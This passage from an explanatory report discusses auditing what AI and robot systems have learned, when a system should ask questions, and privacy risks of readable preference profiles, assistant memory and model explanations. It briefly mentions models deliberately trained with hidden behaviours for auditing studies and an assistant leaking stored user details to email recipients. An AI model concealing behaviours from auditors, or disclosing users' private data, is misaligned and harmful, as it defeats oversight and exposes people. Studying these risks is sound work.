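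For a language model, a tester can estimate the weights from many choices, as *Self-Interpretability* did, and then compare them with the model's own account. If the model reports a behaviour instead of weights, the tester can measure how often that behaviour occurs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a standard for this in advance. On prompts meant to trigger the behaviour, a model had to show it more than half the time and exceed an unmodified model's rate by a margin confidently above 20 percentage points.

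Only seven of the 13 AuditBench models the researchers screened met this standard. Even the people who trained a behaviour into a model can therefore overstate it when they describe it, and an auditor who misses an overstated behaviour may not be entirely to blame.

Checking the model's internals could complement these tests. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compared the parts of a network that contribute to its decisions with the parts that contribute to its reports about them. The two overlapped significantly more in models that reported their preferences accurately. The comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the report, so it might help with objectives that are hard to test by setting up choices. So far it has worked only in a controlled setting with simple learned preferences, and it requires access to the network's internals, which users of commercial chatbots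 don't have.

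## What does it cost in time and privacy?

The owner of the coffee robot can test its displayed weights by staging a few routes, but staging them and answering the robot's questions both take time. Anyone else who sees the weights can also learn something about the owner.

### When is a question worth asking?

A robot should ask a question when the loss it can expect to prevent, over all the remaining tasks, exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. If one answer settles the matter for good, the robot should ask whenever

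remaining tasks × chance of an error × cost of an error > cost of the question

Suppose an error does 10 units of harm and a question does 2. If each task has a 30% chance of an error, the expected harm from the next task alone is 3, so the robot should ask at once. If the chance is 2%, the expected harm is 0.2 per task, and asking breaks even only after ten tasks. The robot should then ask about a laptop it will pass every day for a year, but not about one whose owner is visiting for the weekend. If it is going to ask, it should ask before the first task, because the answer can't prevent errors on tasks it has already done.

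Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a more general version of this rule:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The system asks the question whose value most exceeds its burden on the user, and acts when no question is worth asking. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate these quantities in tasks such as recommending flights and diagnosing illnesses. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

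Some uncertainty isn't worth resolving. The coffee robot takes route B whether the laptop's weight is 0.2 or 0.4, so asking the owner which is right wouldn't help it choose between these two routes. Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule would still assign the answer some value, because the rule measures value in bits of information, so the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

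People sometimes give wrong or useless answers, too. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a robot that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one carries 10 more, and asking a question carries 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time.

| Chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking |
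|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The robot should ask a question when its diagnosis is right less than about 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking were 6, that threshold would fall to 24%, and with a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

The vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't behave this way. They asked about as often when a question cost four times as much, and their stated confidence gave no indication of whether they were right. A robot that relied on its own confidence would therefore interrupt people at the wrong times, so Pathak and Krishna recommend using its measured accuracy instead. They also found that the robot's force sensors could identify why it had dropped an object 99% of the time, while no method based on images exceeded 55%. Checking a sensor first could spare the person a question. (The models were small open ones,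 and a script played the person.)

Asking is also less useful when mistakes are easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) notes that an assistant may then do best to act on an unclear request without asking first. Its method weighs asking against acting, and achieved more with fewer questions than the methods it was compared with. By this reasoning, the robot could guess how much milk its owner likes, but should ask before carrying coffee over a laptop.

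### How many questions will people answer?

*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that only received lessons, and thought it more intelligent and easier to teach. However, constant questions made the interaction undesirable, so the paper proposed letting the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

Long lists of comparisons are much harder to tolerate. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, included a method that needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of options. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes, and the task caused severe fatigue. At that pace, all 153 would take almost two hours. The 256 comparisons that Mahmud and colleagues used to correct a neural network's reward would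 take more than three hours, which may be why a program answered them instead of people.

Some questions also demand more than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, charge each question

1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

where a language model scores readability from 0 to 20 and value from 0 to 10. A question has a high value if the task depends on the answer and only the user can supply it. A clear question about an unstated preference might score 18 and 9, for a cost of 1.2. A confusing request to confirm something the system could look up might score 10 and 2, for a cost of 2.3. When human judges compared conversations with the same number of questions, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

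Zhang and colleagues then limited customer-service agents to between one and three questions. On average, this cut the attention cost from 29.5 to 13.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, while the agents' task reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7. A shopper may accept a slightly worse match to avoid two questions, but a patient probably wouldn't. The users in these tests were simulated, so they never got tired or gave careless answers to end the conversation.

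A system can also waste questions by looking for a fixed preference that doesn't exist. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) separates uncertainty caused by a lack of data from variation in what someone wants. If the owner likes coffee at the desk on some days and on the sofa on others, more questions about the usual place won't help. An and colleagues suggest letting people limit or postpone questions, but haven't tested this.

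### Motion that takes the long way round

A robot can move so that people who don't know its goal can easily guess it, which gives them information without asking for their attention. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) call such motion legible. They call motion predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. Their experiments confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict.

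In an invented example, two people sit 40 cm apart at a table, and the robot starts 100 cm away, midway between them. It is taking a cup to the person on the right. An observer expects it to prefer short paths and interprets its movement using the choice formula, with β set to 0.1 per centimetre.

| Path | Length | Observer's belief, halfway along, that the cup is going to the right |
|---|---|---|
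| Straight to the person | 102 cm | 68% |
| Bent outwards, passing 30 cm to the right of the centre line | 109 cm | 88% |

The bent path is about 7% longer, but it lets the person on the right start clearing a space sooner. The path could also pass over a laptop on that side of the table, and the robot would then have to weigh being understood against following the objective it is trying to reveal.

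*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a robot's exaggerated motion could depart from what people expect. People found it significantly easier to tell where the robot was going when its motion stayed within the limit, but motion beyond the limit confused them and made them significantly less confident.

The extra distance can be worthwhile. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reported that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task shared with a person, and increased trust and comfort. But legible motion can't replace a display of the weights, because it shows the person on the right only where the arm is going, not how the robot weighs an upright cup against a laptop. The thesis also extends the mathematics to deceptive motion.

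### What a readable profile gives away

A robot that stores people's answers doesn't have to ask again, so saving time usually means keeping a record. A readable record is also a set of statements about a person, and sometimes about more than one.

Imagine that Priya and Sam share a flat and a robot. Priya set the robot up, so it keeps a single profile under her name. She opens the profile to raise the weight it gives the laptop and finds a high weight on staying quiet near the study from 9 to 11 on weekdays, learned from 14 corrections. Priya never taught the robot this and leaves for work at eight, and Sam has told her that he leaves at nine.

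The weight alone might have puzzled her, but the note about the corrections makes it fairly clear that Sam is at home. That note is also the most useful part of the explanation because it shows where the rule came from. An and colleagues recommend this kind of explanation because it helps users spot wrong assumptions. For example, a system could tell a user that a suggestion is based on what they accepted on the last three workdays. In a shared home, such explanations also make it easier for people to notice each other's habits.

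AI assistants already store sensitive information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users and found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them and psychological information in 52%. One entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Of the 65 participants who had memory entries, 35% had health information in them, although OpenAI's documentation says the system is trained not to remember sensitive details unless asked. Most entries closely followed what people had written, but one turned a request for bands like Nirvana into "User likes Nirvana."

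In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much of this kind of memory people can see and delete. They invented users with 83 personal details, gave these details to five commercial assistants in ordinary conversations, and then asked the assistants to recall them. The table covers four of the five assistants. The leakage rate measures how often the assistants revealed the details when asked directly.

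| Assistant | Details stored | Details visible in the memory list | Leakage with memory on | Leakage after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |

The fifth, Replika, showed users 38.6% of the details and still had a 13.4% leak rate after deletion. Gemini's leak rate was zero only for direct questions, and indirect ones still recovered a few details.

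Users who read their memory lists would therefore have been misled about what information most of these assistants had. The study used only two invented people, so the exact percentages may not hold for others. Jarin and colleagues chose unusual details to make lucky guesses less likely, so the leaks after deletion are hard to dismiss as coincidence.

Stored details can also reach outsiders. When Gemini wrote and sent emails for a user, it disclosed 59 of the 83 details to the recipient at least once, including health information and a home address that the user had not mentioned in that conversation.

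### Watching the robot instead of reading the profile

Hiding the profile would not fully hide the preferences. A guest who watches the coffee robot take route B can infer that the laptop's weight is above one sixth, using the same reasoning that lets the robot learn from people. *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack based on this kind of inference. The attacker knows the environment and the agent's policy (how it acts in every situation), and calculates a reward function under which those actions are the best ones.

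The test covered eight training methods that add noise to protect privacy, in 24 grid worlds. The methods rely on differential privacy, which guarantees that a small change to the private data can't change the probability of any outcome by much. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When ε is 0.1, no outcome can become more than about 10.5% more likely, apart from a tiny allowance. A smaller ε requires more noise.

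Prakash and colleagues found no tendency for the attacker's version of the reward to become less accurate as ε fell, even when they compared the noisy agents with agents trained without noise. Accuracy should have fallen if the noise had protected the reward. One possible reason is that the attack was too crude to benefit from cleaner data. It located an obstacle in one grid and the rewarding blocks in another, but in a third it wrongly rated a dead end as valuable.

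The attacker also knew far more than a guest would, since a guest sees only some of the robot's choices. But noise can't completely hide an owner's preferences, because a robot that continues to act on them has to reveal something about them. Prakash and colleagues give the example of a recommender trained separately for each user, whose suggestions could leak that user's ratings.

### When the explanation reveals the training data

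Explanations can also expose people whose data helped train a system. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies attackers who already have someone's record and want to know whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive, for example if all the data came from a clinic.

An attacker can use explanations that give each feature's influence on a prediction to guess whether a record was in the training data. A model's predictions tend to be more confident on examples it was trained on, so small changes to those examples hardly affect the predictions, and the influences are all small. The attacker calculates how much the influences vary and guesses that the record was included if the variation is below a threshold.

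This attack worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, each with hundreds or thousands of features, but failed on images and on two sets of records with far fewer features. Models that had partly memorised their training data (overfitted) were more vulnerable. The explanation did not help attackers who could already see how wrong each prediction was, so it adds the most risk when the system reveals little else.

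Explanations that show training examples are much riskier. When records had many features, Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost the entire dataset from such explanations, and people from minorities were at particular risk. Yet in Towers and colleagues' *Ms. Pac-Man* study, clips from training were the only explanation that helped people do better than guessing for every goal. Those clips showed a program playing a game, but if a robot had learned from Priya and Sam, its clips would show them.

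Later researchers have found more ways to exploit explanations. *DeepLeak* (2026) describes attacks that infer a person's race or gender from an explanation, and others that reconstruct faces.

### Which remedies keep the profile readable?

The table applies five common remedies to the rule about the study.

| Remedy | Who is still likely to learn about Sam's mornings | What happens to readability |
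|---|---|---|
| Process data on the robot | Priya | Unchanged |
| Keep separate profiles | The company, and Priya if she watches the robot | Each person sees only part of what drives it |
| Describe preferences more coarsely | Possibly nobody, if the wording is vague enough | Priya can't tell when or where the rule applies |
| Add noise to the displayed weights | Priya, since the rule is still there | The numbers become unreliable |
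| Delete the rule | Anyone with access to another copy | The profile is complete only if the robot also stops using the rule |

Processing on the device protects the household from the company and anyone who breaks into its servers. Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping the most sensitive memories local and passing on only protected versions for other tasks. But local processing doesn't solve Sam's problem, which is with Priya.

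Separate profiles address his problem more directly. An and colleagues propose storing each person's preferences separately from the method for reconciling them, so the assistant can tell a missing preference from a disagreement. Priya's profile would contain only what she taught the robot. If it refused to vacuum at 9:30, it could tell her that someone else's preference applied, but she could easily guess whose, because only two people live in the flat. The robot would also have to recognise who was correcting it, which may require more data about both of them.

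A coarser description, such as "quiet in the mornings", hides the study and the hours. Sam could accept that, but Priya wouldn't know whether the robot would grind coffee at seven. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* tested a similar approach, applied before the data reaches the assistant. Its tool rewrites "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" as a general question about quitting. More than 94% of its rewritten queries avoided linking sensitive information to the user. Without that link, the assistant can't show the user a false belief about their health, but it also can't use a true one to adapt its answers.

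Noise works poorly in a display that people use to correct a robot. The owner of the coffee robot needs to tell a laptop weight of 0.05 from one of 0.17. Noise with a typical size of 0.15 would hide that difference from both a guest and the owner. If the robot drew new noise each time, someone could average 100 readings and reduce the error to about 0.015. If it kept the same noise, the owner would always see the same wrong number.

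Adding noise in the explanation method has a similar drawback. Shokri and colleagues' attack did no better than guessing against SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over many slightly altered copies of an input. But those copies can be unlike anything in the real data, which can make the explanation less faithful.

Deletion leaves the profile readable only if it removes the preference from everything the robot uses. Jarin and colleagues' results show that commercial assistants can fall far short of this. Even if deletion works perfectly, the robot will start vacuuming outside the study at 9:30, Sam will stop it, and within a couple of weeks it may have learned the rule again. A lasting instruction not to learn from corrections near the study would prevent the relearning, but the vacuuming would wake Sam.

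Separate profiles with local storage seem best for a home like this one because each person can still read and correct all of their own preferences, although the profiles can't hide what the robot does.

### Who has a right to see an inferred profile?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Participants in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories, including memory entries, and donated them to the researchers.

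When a machine makes an important decision about people, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on what this means is the EU Court of Justice's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), often called the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a mobile phone provider refused someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The person asked for information about its logic to understand the basis of the calculation and, if necessary, correct it.

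The court ruled in February 2025 that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The equivalent for the coffee robot would be to tell its owner that it would have taken route B if the laptop weight had been 0.17, which is more useful than a printout of its code.

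A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. This lets an outsider examine the material even if the person never sees it.

However, the right to an explanation covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The earlier SCHUFA ruling included credit scores when, as Mondaq reports, a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. A robot's route or a film recommendation would rarely qualify. People would still have the ordinary right to a copy of their data, but the copy may list what a system has recorded without explaining how much each item counts.

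Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing access and deletion rights to assistants' long-term memory. Companies would have to disclose everything about a user that can influence the assistant's future behaviour, and deleted information could no longer affect its answers or actions. A memory list that showed half of what the assistant had stored would not meet that standard.

A right of access doesn't settle the matter between Priya and Sam. If the robot's maker holds the profile and Priya asks for a copy, her request covers the rule about the study, which is partly Sam's personal data. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, disputes over third parties' data go to the authority or court, as disputes over trade secrets do. If everything stays on a robot that the couple run for themselves, the GDPR may not apply, because it excludes purely household activity, and they would have to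 resolve the matter themselves.
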